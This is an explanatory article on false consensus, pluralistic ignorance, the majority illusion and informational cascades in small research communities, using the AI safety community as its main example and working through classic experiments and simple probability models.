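# False consensus in small research communities and how to correct for it

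## What false consensus means and how it is measured

False consensus is a mistaken impression of how many people share a view. A researcher who believes that most colleagues agree with her, when most of them don't, is wrong about her colleagues even if she is right about the question itself. Social psychologists have written about such errors since the 1920s. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House named the best known of them, the false consensus effect, in 1977. Scientists, like anyone else, guess what their colleagues think, and they act on these guesses when they pick a topic, referee a paper or tell a journalist what "the field" thinks. In a small research community, where people share offices, funders and reading lists, a wrong guess can go uncorrected for a long time. The AI safety community, a network of people trying to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, is a much-discussed modern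 case.

A first-order belief is what a person thinks about the question itself, for instance that advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. A second-order belief is what a person thinks others believe about it, for instance that the typical AI researcher would also answer 10%. Evidence about AI bears on the first-order belief, while a good survey of AI researchers can settle the second-order one.

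A difference of opinion between two groups is not in itself false consensus, because each group may be right about what the other believes. Suppose AI safety researchers put the risk of extinction at 20%, other AI researchers put it at 5%, and each group knows the other's figure. At least one group is wrong about the risk, but neither is misjudging how widely its view is shared.

### Three separate errors

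A person can misjudge the views of their own group. If 40 of the 100 researchers at an institute favour a research programme and a member thinks that 80 do, the member has a false second-order belief about their colleagues. Asking those colleagues, preferably in private, would correct it.

A person can also wrongly assume that their group represents the wider field. Suppose 80 of the 100 do favour the programme and the member knows this, but assumes that 80% of the whole discipline favours it too, when the true figure is 30%. Polling the institute again would only produce the same 80%. Correcting the error requires a survey with a wider sampling frame, the list from which a survey draws its respondents.

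Counting dependent opinions as independent evidence is a different mistake, because a person can make it even when they know exactly what everyone thinks. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) gives an everyday example. Someone asks several coworkers about a proposed policy and hears support from each of them, then learns that they all got their information from a single colleague. The coworkers do agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seemed.

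Endorsements are weaker evidence when people repeat one another than when they investigate independently. Suppose someone starts at even odds on a claim, and a colleague who has investigated it independently is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. Each independent endorsement doubles the odds, so four raise them to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the four colleagues are only repeating what a fifth told them, the odds double once, to 2 to 1, or 67%. Real communities fall between these cases, since a colleague who heard an argument from a friend still adds some evidence if they checked it and could have rejected it. So it helps to ask people for their independent impressions, the views they would hold without deferring to others.

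"False consensus" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Yousif and colleagues use it for agreement that derives from one source, while Ross, Greene and House used it for a pattern in people's estimates of agreement. The two meanings have little in common, and a community could have either problem without the other.

### False consensus, pluralistic ignorance and false uniqueness

In most experiments, the false consensus effect means that people who hold a view estimate it to be more common than people who reject it do. Textbooks often define it more strongly. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, defines it as overestimating how far others share one's beliefs, preferences and behaviours. The difference between the two groups' estimates and the overestimate often occur together, but one can occur without the other.

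In *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, Wynes, Davis and colleagues surveyed 211 report authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. They asked what the respondents expected on matters such as warming by 2100, and what they thought their peers would answer on average. Because the answers were numbers, there were no "holders" and "non-holders" to compare, and the equivalent test is whether people who gave higher answers also guessed higher for their peers. They did, so respondents with extreme expectations thought they were closer to the community's average than they were.

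Pluralistic ignorance describes a group in which most members privately hold one view but believe that most others hold another. Researchers' attitudes to null results (findings of no effect) fit this description. According to the Center for Open Science's *Open Scholarship Survey Shows Disparities in Open Practices*, over 75% of respondents support reporting such results, but fewer than half think their colleagues do.

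A group can show both pluralistic ignorance and the false consensus effect, although the two may look like opposites. The review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) describes the false consensus effect statistically as a positive correlation between what people report about themselves and what they estimate about others, and pluralistic ignorance as a difference between the group's average estimate and its actual position. For example, everyone in a group can underestimate how many members hold a view, while those who hold it still give higher estimates than those who don't.

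False uniqueness is the opposite of false consensus. People who hold a view give lower estimates of how common it is than people who reject it. For example, AI safety researchers would show false uniqueness if they thought hardly anyone outside their circle shared their worry, and unworried people gave a higher estimate.

Psychologists also use the term more loosely to mean seeing oneself as better than other people, and the example from research communities is of this kind. Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024), in *Bounded research ethicality*, asked 11,050 researchers in Sweden how well they followed good research practice compared with others in their field. About 44% placed themselves above their peers and under 1% below. These self-rankings don't show what the researchers believe about their colleagues' opinions.

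### The two basic measures

False consensus is usually measured by the gap, which is the average estimate given by people who hold a view minus the average estimate given by people who don't. A positive gap counts as false consensus and a negative gap as false uniqueness. The other measure is the error, which is an estimate minus the true share. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013) point out in *False Consensus About False Consensus* that some studies use the error instead of the gap, so two papers on "false consensus" can measure different quantities.

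Suppose 40 of 100 researchers hold some view. Those 40 guess, on average, that 65% of the group shares it, while the other 60 guess 45%, a gap of 20 points. The average guess across the whole group is 0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 45 = 53%, which is 13 points above the true 40%. The holders overestimate by 25 points and the others by 5.

If the true share is instead 70% and the two guesses stay the same, the gap is still 20 points, so the usual measure gives the same false consensus effect. But both groups now underestimate support for the view, the holders by 5 points and the others by 25. The average guess rises to 59%, only because holders make up more of the group, and is 11 points below the true share.

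A few more invented cases show how freely the two measures can vary.

| Case | True share | Holders' guess | Non-holders' guess | Gap | Average guess | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 65% | 45% | +20 | 53% | +13 |
| Same guesses, larger true share | 70% | 65% | 45% | +20 | 59% | −11 |
| Pluralistic ignorance | 70% | 45% | 25% | +20 | 39% | −31 |
| Errors that cancel out | 50% | 60% | 40% | +20 | 50% | 0 |
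| False uniqueness | 40% | 35% | 55% | −20 | 47% | +7 |

In the pluralistic ignorance case, a large majority holds the view, but both camps think only a minority does. The 20-point gap does not show this. Where the errors cancel out, the group's average guess is correct even though every individual guess is 10 points off.

The gap between the two camps' estimates is a popular measure partly because researchers can compute it without knowing the true share. Since both camps are estimating the same number, a gap also proves that at least one of them is wrong.

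False consensus doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. Galesic and colleagues cite Dawes and Mulford's argument that a person's own view is legitimate evidence about what people think. Suppose two people know nothing about a group and treat every possible level of support for a view, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After counting their own view as evidence, the one who holds it should estimate that two-thirds of the group does, and the one who doesn't should estimate one-third. Their estimates differ by 33 percentage points, even though both followed the rules of probability.

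The justified gap between people's estimates shrinks quickly as they learn each other's views. If two people who disagree both know the views of the same 30 colleagues, and those colleagues are a fair sample, the justified gap is only 1/33, or about 3 percentage points. A gap of 20 points among people who talk every week would need another explanation, and an unrepresentative set of colleagues is an obvious candidate.

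Measuring the error requires knowing the true share of people who hold a view, which can be hard to obtain. In *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences*, Ferguson, Littman and colleagues (2023) asked social scientists to estimate opinion across their whole discipline. They compared these estimates with the respondents' own views, but the respondents were all either researchers who had published in highly cited journals or doctoral students at top-ranked departments. As Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge, if this elite is keener on open science than the rest of the discipline, a respondent could be right about the discipline and still appear to guess too low. The same problem arises whenever people estimate opinion across a whole field and their estimates are compared with the views of only part of it.

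The wording of the question also affects the measured gap. Galesic and colleagues model a person who estimates a share by recalling members of their own circle. Suppose half the circle holds the view, and the person remembers only 80% of whichever kind of member the question mentions. The person answers 0.8 × 50 = 40% when asked what percentage hold the view, and also 40% when asked what percentage reject it, which implies that 60% hold it. If a survey asked holders about holders and non-holders about non-holders, the gap would be 40 − 60 = −20 points, which would look like false uniqueness even though everyone's circles and memories were identical. In this model the distortion disappears if everyone estimates both percentages and makes them add up to 100.

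### Why small research communities are exposed

The AI safety community is the network of researchers, organisations and funders trying to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Its central concern is existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future in some similar way. Some members do technical work, such as testing AI systems for dangerous abilities or studying how to make them pursue the goals their developers intend (known as alignment). Others work on policy. Members work in nonprofits, universities, government institutes and AI companies, and in 2025 the organisations devoted to AI safety had roughly a thousand full-time staff. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the community's ideas to the study of existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good) and longtermism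 (the view that the far future matters greatly for what we should do now).

Members hold a range of views, so they can misjudge how common each view is. In *aog's Shortform*, the forum writer aog describes two influential clusters. One, which includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the campaign group Pause AI, thinks catastrophe is likely and wants to pause or stop AI development. The other, which includes the research nonprofits Redwood and METR and the AI company Anthropic, works on practical safety techniques alongside the AI labs. The writer adds that even within each cluster, most people disagree on many important questions.

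Self-selection is probably the most basic reason that members of a small research community might overestimate how many others share their views. People seldom devote their careers to preventing a catastrophe they consider impossible, so those who join the community already differ from those who don't. A member who estimates opinion across AI research from the AI researchers they know is therefore using a biased sample. The selection ratio measures this bias as how many times more likely someone who holds a view is to be in the member's circle than someone who doesn't.

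Shared funders are a second filter, because they influence which projects exist and so whom a member meets at work. Applicants also have some reason to echo the funder's views or keep quiet where they disagree, and when they do, people hear more agreement than there is in private. Money for AI safety is fairly concentrated. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of estimates based on public information, puts donations by the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving at $400 million in 2025, more than six times the $60 million from Longview Philanthropy. Its forecasts for 2026 are $1 billion and $350 million, respectively.

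When most members of a community read the same web forums and go to the same events, their opinions are not independent. A single persuasive essay can produce hundreds of agreeing readers, and a newcomer who meets ten of them may think they have found ten separate reasons to believe its claims. Shared venues also distort members' view of their own community. According to *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, the most visible members of a group tend to be those who most strongly embody whatever sets it apart from other groups. Someone who judges the community by its most frequent posters may well think it is more extreme than it is.

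Outside contacts could correct some of this if members had enough of them. In *AI Safety's Berkeley Bubble*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer recalls a discussion about where to put a headquarters. Participants weighed nature walks, food delivery and ticks, but hardly mentioned regular contact with people unlike themselves. Academics also kept their distance. Until quite recently, most wrote off alignment research as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Academics who dismiss a subject rarely argue about it, so members probably heard less disagreement than there was.

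## Experiments on how people estimate agreement

In the best-known experiment on false consensus, Ross, Greene and House asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent" (*The "False Consensus Effect"*, 1977). Students who refused still got credit for taking part. Each student privately agreed or refused, then estimated how many others would agree.

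Overall, 60% agreed. On average, those who agreed estimated that 62% of students would agree, while those who refused estimated 33%.

The researchers also described the sandwich-board request to 104 other students and asked what they would do. Another 320 students each read one of four short stories that ended in a choice, such as whether to pay a speeding fine or contest it in court.

| Choice | Share who made it | Their average guess | Everyone else's average guess | Gap |
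|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let a supermarket use one's comments in an advert | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% | +18.3 |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% | +21.5 |
| Pay a speeding fine | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% | +20.1 |
| Vote for a cutback in the space programme | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% | +8.9 |
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" (imagined) | 53% | 64.6% | 31.2% | +33.4 |
| Wear "Repent" (imagined) | 51% | 58.3% | 29.7% | +28.6 |
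| Wear "Eat at Joe's" (real) | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% | +17.5 |
| Wear "Repent" (real) | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% | +40.2 |

Every gap is positive, but people did not always overestimate support for their own choice. Of the students who read the term-paper story, 80% preferred to work alone, yet those students guessed that only 67% would. The 20% who preferred group work thought that 54% of students agreed with them. In three of the eight rows of the original data, a majority underestimated its own size, which doesn't fit the common textbook definition of false consensus.

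Another 80 students answered 34 usable questions about themselves and estimated how "college students in general" would answer. On 32 of the questions, students who gave a particular answer estimated it to be more common than the other students did. The gap was largest for predictions about the world, the questions most like a research forecast. Students who expected a woman to join the US Supreme Court within a decade thought 63% of students expected it too, while the others guessed 35%. Questions about everyday activities, such as playing tennis or watching television, produced no significant gaps.

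The students also judged the personalities of people who made each choice. Those who refused to wear the board drew stronger conclusions about someone who wore it than about someone who refused. Those who agreed to wear it drew about equally strong conclusions about both. If researchers do the same, they may attribute a colleague's dissent to temperament when the colleague weighed the evidence differently.

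The basic finding has held up well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the supermarket story with 7,205 people and the speeding story with 7,827. The gaps were 26 and 24 points, both larger than in the original. Several other classic findings shrank to almost nothing in the same project.

In 1985 Brian Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests from 23 studies, as Zubrod and colleagues recount. The average effect was moderate, a correlation of 0.31 between people's own choices and their estimates of others' choices. If the two camps are equally large, this equals a gap of about 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of how widely guesses vary) between their estimates. The two replications by Klein and colleagues found gaps of 1.18 and 0.95 standard deviations, so the famous stories produce larger effects than most tests do.

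Mullen and colleagues also found that the effect was smaller when people answered many questions, when they stated their own choice before estimating, and when they estimated opinion in a very broad population. A long survey that asks researchers for their own views first will therefore probably show a smaller gap than the sandwich-board experiment did.

### How much of the gap is bias

Psychologists use the term "projection" for inferring from oneself to others. Some projection is reasonable, as Dawes argued. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) used a measure designed to detect only projection beyond that reasonable amount.

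Researchers calculate the truly false consensus effect from one person's answers to many questions and that person's estimates of the share of people who agree with each. For each question, they subtract the true share from the person's estimate. The effect is the correlation between these errors and the person's own answers, with agreement counted as 1 and disagreement as 0. A positive correlation means that the person's estimates err higher, on average, on questions where they agree than on questions where they disagree.

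Krueger and Clement illustrate this with someone who likes three film actors and dislikes a fourth. The person could guess boldly or cautiously how popular the actors are.

| Actor | True share of fans | Person's own view | Bold guess | Error | Cautious guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | Likes | 80% | +10 | 60% | −10 |
| B | 70% | Likes | 80% | +10 | 60% | −10 |
| C | 30% | Likes | 80% | +50 | 60% | +30 |
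| D | 30% | Dislikes | 20% | −10 | 40% | +10 |

In both sets of guesses, the person projects their own taste onto everyone else. The errors in the bold guesses have a correlation of 0.66 with the person's likes, so the person projects too much. For the cautious guesses the correlation is −0.17, so the person projects too little.

In the main experiment, 122 students at Brown University agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry". They then estimated how many people would agree with each. Before estimating, some students read a warning that people's own answers distort such estimates, which also described the direction of the distortion. Others saw the true figure after each estimate, some got both the warning and the true figures, and the rest got neither.

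Neither the warning nor the feedback reduced the truly false consensus effect. The average correlation was 0.12 without help, 0.15 with the warning, 0.16 with feedback and 0.22 with both, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Feedback did cut the average error in the estimates from about 22 points to 19. The ordinary gap between those who agreed and those who disagreed also fell, from 13 points without help to 9 with both, but this too could be due to chance. With only about 30 students in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

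Another problem is that the comparison figures came from a national sample of adults. Students who pictured their fellow students when estimating could show a positive correlation without projecting, because students tend to resemble one another. In the national sample, 47% said criticism hurts them terribly, compared with 61% of the students in a follow-up experiment. Some of the measured bias may therefore come from mistaking one's own group for the wider population.

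Krueger and Clement also tested whether people would still project their own choices onto others after learning what those others had chosen. They described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked them to imagine meeting some of its participants by chance. The students heard about one participant, then three, then 20, all of whom had agreed to wear the sign. Before hearing about anyone, students who would have worn the sign gave estimates of the share who agreed that were 20 percentage points higher than those of students who would have refused. After the students heard that all 20 had agreed, the gap was still 15 points, with average estimates of 67% and 52%.

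If every level of agreement had seemed equally likely at the start, both groups should have ended above 90% and less than 5 points apart. Part of the problem is that people learn too little from samples of any kind. Another 97 students estimated the share of blue chips in an urn after imagining 20 random draws, all blue. Their estimates averaged 84%, but the correct answer was 95%. Most did not change their estimate after the first blue chip, yet people seem to give far more weight to their own opinion, which is also a sample of one.

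The word "ineradicable" in the paper's subtitle is too strong, because Krueger and Clement themselves cite a 1986 study by George Goethals in which the bias disappeared when people saw samples that matched the real distribution of opinion. Such a sample shows people roughly how common each opinion is, so they don't have to guess how far to adjust, as they do after a warning about the bias.

### Why people project

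The simplest explanation for false consensus is selective exposure, in which people mix with others like themselves and generalise from them. The best test is to control what people see, as Luzsa and Mayr did in 2021 with artificial news feeds. Zubrod and colleagues report that feeds matching participants' attitudes led them to overestimate public support for their own views, especially when the feeds showed high agreement and many "likes". The experimenters chose the feeds, so the participants' existing habits can't explain the result. People with a strong interest in the topic were more sceptical of these signals, and researchers may be too.

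Bunker and Varnum (2021) studied people's actual use of social media and found that heavier users showed larger false consensus effects for political attitudes, personality traits and social motives, but the differences were smaller than laypeople expected. This evidence is weaker because people who project more may also be drawn to social media for other reasons.

A similar pattern appears with offline contacts. Galesic and colleagues asked 104 people about ten characteristics, including smoking and belief in God. The more two camps differed in what they reported about their own social circles, the more they differed in their estimates for the whole United States, with a correlation of 0.89. But the same people supplied both numbers, and they may have projected their own views onto both their friends and the country.

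Another possible cause is salience, meaning that one's own view comes to mind more easily than anyone else's. In Krueger and Clement's most relevant experiment, 97 students learned whether one randomly chosen stranger agreed with a statement. They guessed the stranger's estimate of how many people in general would agree, then gave their own final estimate. They had clearly noticed the stranger's answer, because they expected strangers who agreed to give estimates 17 points higher than strangers who disagreed. Yet the stranger's answer shifted their final estimates by less than 10 points, while their own answer shifted them by 21. So people can notice another person's view, and even expect that person to project it, without giving it as much weight as their own. The results of Mullen and colleagues also count against salience, since stating one's own view first ought to make it more salient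 but was associated with a smaller false consensus effect.

People may also overestimate agreement because they interpret the same question differently. When asked whether AI is dangerous, one researcher may think of biased hiring software and another of human extinction. Each may assume that colleagues have the same danger in mind and would answer as they do. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports larger effects for questions that leave more room for interpretation, and confirmed this in an experiment comparing general questions with specific ones. Precise wording should therefore remove some apparent false consensus among researchers, but it can't help where they misjudge colleagues on a question they all understand the same way.

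Motivation may also play a part, since people find it comforting to think their choices are normal. Sherman, Presson and Chassin tested this in 1984 by threatening people's self-esteem to see whether they projected more, and Krueger and Clement cite their work as evidence that self-protection can strengthen the effect. But Krueger and Clement's own results barely changed when they adjusted for how socially desirable each statement was, so the wish to look good doesn't seem necessary for projection, though it can add to it.

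In all these explanations, people's own views shape their estimates of others, but their estimates could instead shape their views. Someone who thinks most colleagues favour a research programme may come to favour it for that reason. In an experiment by Agostinelli and colleagues (1992), people received arbitrary feedback about their performance on a problem-solving task and then showed the usual false consensus bias. Because the feedback was arbitrary, their estimates of others can't have caused it, so people do project from themselves onto others.

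Conformity may still add to false consensus. In Krueger and Clement's sandwich-board test, 43% of students who answered after hearing that others had agreed said they would wear the sign, compared with 31% of those who answered beforehand. Krueger and Clement treat this result as evidence against conformity because the difference fell just short of statistical significance. But the 12-point difference is in the direction that conformity predicts, so the question remains open.

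### When a group misjudges a view it shares

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's 1993 work on student drinking provides a standard example of pluralistic ignorance. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) summarises the finding that most students believe their peers are uniformly more comfortable with campus drinking than they are themselves. This is likely because students can see each other drink but can't see each other's discomfort, so a student who drinks at a party despite having doubts appears to everyone else to have none.

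The students who refused to wear the sandwich board needed to rely less on their own choice when estimating what others would do, while those who were uneasy about drinking would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own feelings. Telling researchers to stop assuming that colleagues agree with them could therefore make their estimates less accurate in a community where many people privately doubt the official line. Because the right correction depends on what members privately think, later researchers tried telling groups that they had misperceived their own norms.

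### From students to experts

Everyday choices are useful for studying projection because researchers can often find out what share of people actually made them. A post on the behavioural science blog Data Colada reports that 42% of a set of shoppers had bought laundry detergent. Buyers guessed that the share was 69%, and non-buyers guessed 29%. But few people discuss detergent with strangers, so they have little besides their own behaviour to go on. Researchers read one another's papers and argue at conferences, which should make them less reliant on projection, at least on questions that colleagues discuss openly.

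Professional experience does not seem to eliminate the effect. The climate experts surveyed by Wynes and colleagues showed a version of it when they estimated their peers' expectations. Furnas and LaPira (2024), whose work Zubrod and colleagues summarise, found that lobbyists, journalists and other unelected political elites had estimates of public opinion that reflected their own views. Marketing managers also worry about projecting their tastes onto customers. In pilot studies by Herzog, Hattula and Dahl (2021), their most common remedy was to suppress their personal preferences.

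Lobbyists and marketing managers estimate the opinions of a large public, though, whereas a researcher judging 50 colleagues knows many of them by name and may remember what they said last week. Krueger and Clement's students knew the other people only as anonymous answers or numbers, and the paper doesn't establish whether people also neglect the views of individuals they know well. Student experiments give good reason to look for false consensus among experts, but we can't use them to predict its size in a particular field.

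## Models of how a selected circle misleads its members

The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended projection in 1989. Ross, Greene and House had treated the difference between the two camps' estimates as a sign of egocentric thinking, but Dawes thought people were right to count their own choice as evidence about what others would choose.

A decade later, Dawes (1999) restated the argument in *A message from psychologists to economists* by comparing it to drawing chips from a bag. If one person draws a blue chip and another draws a red one, they should not make the same guess about the share of blue chips. If one draw did not change a guess, neither would the next, and even 100,000 draws would leave it unchanged. Some colleagues objected that a person is not a random draw from the student body. Dawes replied that a participant's own choice is as informative about other students as the previous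 participant's choice, which anyone would accept as evidence.

### What one's own view is worth

The estimates of two-thirds for a holder and one-third for a non-holder come from a short calculation, in which every possible share of supporters, p, is equally likely at the start. The chance that any one member holds the view is p, so to a person who holds it, a share of 80% is four times as plausible as a share of 20%. Weighting every possible share by p and taking the average gives

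∫p² dp ÷ ∫p dp = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

For someone who rejects the view, the weight is 1 − p and the average comes to 1/3. If a person knows the views of n members, k of whom hold the view, the weight is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ and the best estimate is

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

The formula goes back to Laplace in the 18th century, and Krueger and Clement credit Dawes with bringing it to the study of consensus. The formula gives an estimate of 75% for two supporters out of two, and 80% for three out of three.

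The students who agreed to wear the sandwich board and those who refused differed by 29 points, less than the 33 that this calculation allows. Ross and colleagues reported eight gaps for their stories and sandwich-board requests, and only one was clearly larger than 33 points.

But the students did know something about one another. If members of both camps know the choices of the same m other people in addition to their own, the justified gap shrinks to 1 ÷ (m + 3). A gap of 20 percentage points, typical of the classic stories, would therefore be justified for someone who had information about only two other students. Stanford undergraduates probably knew more than that, at least about everyday choices.

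The justified gap also depends on what people can assume beforehand. In an example from Dawes, three people respond to two statements, and one person endorses the first while two endorse the second. Someone who knows these totals, but not which statement is more popular, should treat their own endorsement of a statement as 2-to-1 evidence that it is the more popular one. They should then estimate the share of people who endorse it as 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. For a statement they reject, the estimate is 4/9. These estimates have a smaller average squared error than guessing 1/2 every time (2/81 against 1/36), but the gap between them is only 11 points. In a population that tends to be nearly unanimous one way or the other, the justified gap would be larger than 33 points.

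Dawes also had evidence that projection helps. He and Matthew Mulford asked students in Oregon to guess how most students at Berkeley had answered a personality questionnaire. The guesses were fairly accurate when the students expected Berkeley to agree with them, and not at all accurate when they expected it to disagree. An earlier study by Stephen Hoch shows that people's own views help them predict a group's views only if they resemble that group. Consumers who predicted other consumers' survey answers gave their own answers too little weight. MBA students who made the same predictions did not, because their own answers tended to be the opposite of the consumers'.

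### Correcting for selection

A researcher's circle is usually a better sample of her own community than of the wider field. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 researchers in a field hold some view. If 12% of the holders but only 0.75% of the others end up in a particular circle, the circle will have 24 holders and 6 non-holders. The selection ratio is 12 ÷ 0.75 = 16.

A member who knows all 30 views, including her own, and takes the circle for a fair sample of the field will estimate support at (24 + 1) ÷ (30 + 2), or 78%. The true figure is 20%. She could have found it by working with odds, because selection multiplies the odds of meeting a holder by the selection ratio:

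field odds = circle odds ÷ selection ratio.

The circle's odds are 24 to 6, or 4 to 1. Dividing by 16 gives odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. The same circle could come from very different fields.

| Selection ratio | Share in the circle | Implied share in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 50% |
| 8 | 80% | 33% |
| 16 | 80% | 20% |
| 32 | 80% | 11% |

Successive filters multiply, so four modest ones can produce a ratio of 16. This happens if holders are twice as likely as non-holders to enter a research area, then twice as likely to win funding, twice as likely to move to the city where the community lives, and twice as likely to join a given office.

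Meeting more people of the same kind would only make the researcher more confident. If 240 out of 300 acquaintances agree with her, her naive estimate is 80%, which is still wrong by 60 points. She can't learn the selection ratio from within her circle, but she can estimate it from a survey of the whole field. If such a survey put support at 50%, she would learn that her circle's ratio on this question was 4, and she could try the same ratio on closely related questions. She couldn't use it for every question, because a circle that selects strongly for worry about human extinction may hardly select for opinions about which technical methods work.

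The correction also depends on whom she wants to know about. If she wants to know what her own community thinks, and her circle is typical of it, the right ratio is 1 and her naive estimate needs no correction. People seem to project less onto groups they don't belong to. In an earlier study that Krueger and Clement describe, participants showed the truly false consensus effect when they judged the general population or their own sex, but not when they judged the opposite sex. A member of the AI safety community who thinks of other AI researchers as outsiders may therefore not project onto them at all, and may instead err by relying on a stereotype.

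None of this is evidence for or against the view. The 24 people who hold it may have joined the circle because they had studied the question and most of the field hadn't.

### The majority illusion

People can get a false impression of how common an opinion is even if nobody chooses friends for their views. On average, people have fewer friends than their friends do, because popular people are counted as friends by many others. Network scientists call this the friendship paradox. If the popular people share an unusual opinion, almost everyone will find it more common among their friends than it is in the whole group.

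*The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (Lerman, Yan and Wu, 2015) illustrates the point with a network of 14 people, three of whom have some trait. Each of the other 11 sees the trait in at least half of their contacts. If three different people have the trait and the links stay the same, none of the other 11 sees it in as many as half of their contacts.

An invented group of 11 researchers, three senior and eight junior, shows how this affects estimates. The seniors all talk to one another, and each junior talks to two seniors and one other junior. Only the seniors hold a certain view, so its true share is 27%. Two of each junior's three contacts hold the view. Each senior has seven or eight contacts, two of whom hold it, which is close to the true share. If all 11 took their contacts as typical, the juniors would guess 67% and the seniors about 27%. The average guess would be 56%, about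 twice the true share. If three juniors held the view instead, and each senior talked to two of them, nobody would find it in more than a third of their contacts.

In the first version, people who hold the view give lower estimates of its support than people who don't. By the usual measure this is false uniqueness, with a gap of −39 points, even though the group as a whole greatly overestimates support. A preference for like-minded company has the opposite effect on the gap, because holders then meet mostly other holders. A community could have both problems, in which case their effects on the gap would partly cancel, but the estimates would still have large errors.

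Lerman and colleagues simulated networks of 10,000 people in which 5% had a given trait. In the networks with the most unequal numbers of contacts, 60% to 80% of people could see the trait in most of their contacts. To get such figures, the researchers moved the trait to the best-connected people and rewired the network so that most of those people's contacts were poorly connected. When they assigned a trait to 20% of the blogs in a real network of political blogs, up to 60% or 70% of blogs could have the trait in most of their neighbours. The effect was weaker in a co-authorship network of high-energy physicists, in which well-connected authors tended to work with one another.

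The researchers assigned the trait themselves in all these cases, so the percentages show what is possible, not how opinions are actually distributed. Still, a community in which a few writers have many readers, and the readers seldom talk to one another, is probably more like the network of blogs than the network of physicists.

Members of small groups can also be misled. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) uses the friendship network of a karate club with 34 members. If eight particular members held an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 would find it in at least half of their friends. According to *On the Graph Theory of Majority Illusions* (2023), some network structures make it impossible for most members to be misled in this way, while others allow every member to be misled.

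Working out whether a given network is vulnerable can be very hard. *What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?* (2026) recounts proofs that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large network. But a community can much more easily check whether its members are currently under an illusion, by asking them what they think and whom they talk to and counting the answers.

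An illusory majority can also turn into a real one. If each junior in the group of 11 adopts a view as soon as more than half of their contacts hold it, all eight will adopt the seniors' view at once. All 11 people will then agree, but their agreement will rest on whatever evidence the three seniors had.

### How much evidence agreement carries

Perfectly rational people can end up in the same position. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new research method. The method is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private clue that is correct with probability p, and can see what earlier people chose but not their clues. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

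1. The first person follows their own clue, so everyone else can infer what it was.
2. Suppose the first person adopted the method. The second adopts it too if their own clue is favourable. If it is unfavourable, the two clues cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.
3. If both of them adopted, the third person adopts whatever their own clue. The first clue was certainly favourable and the second probably was, and together these outweigh a single unfavourable one.
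4. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted in any case, and so learns nothing from that choice. The fourth is in the same position as the third was, and so is everyone afterwards.

An informational cascade begins when a person's action no longer depends on their private information. If the first two people both reject, a cascade of rejection begins. If they choose differently, the third person is in the same position as the first.

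When each clue is right 70% of the time, a cascade has a 79% chance of starting within the first two people, and about a quarter of cascades are wrong. The thousandth person in line will therefore choose correctly about 75% of the time, hardly better than the 70% they would get by following their own clue. Almost nobody's action reveals their clue, but if people shared their clues and took a majority vote, a group of 11 would be right 92% of the time and a group of 51 more than 99% of the time.

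Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a paper, and so has some reason to think less of it. A third referee who learns of two rejections has even more reason, although the second rejection may have been based largely on the first. Cascades rest on so few clues that a modest amount of new public evidence can reverse them, and a long-standing consensus may be no sturdier than a recent one.

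*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) reviews laboratory tests of the model, which gave mixed results. Groups generally wasted information much as the model predicts. Participants sometimes trusted their own clue when they should have followed the crowd, which helped those who chose after them. They also failed to realise that choices made late in a cascade carry no information. In theory, groups eventually reach the right answer if it is possible for someone to have evidence strong enough to outweigh any crowd.

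Unlike the people in the basic model, researchers can also explain their reasons. Cascades are therefore most likely when colleagues can see a decision but not the reasons for it, such as when a funder backs a project or a well-regarded scientist changes topic.

Most opinions in a research community are neither pure copies nor fully independent. For numerical estimates, a standard formula puts a figure on what lies between. Suppose n people each make an estimate, their errors all have the same variance v, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The variance of the group's average is then (v ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The average of m fully independent estimates would have a variance of v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

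m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

With a correlation r of 0.3, 50 people count as 50 ÷ 15.7, or about 3, independent people. A thousand people would count as only slightly more, because the number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 3.3 here. With a correlation of 0.1, the 50 would count as about 8.

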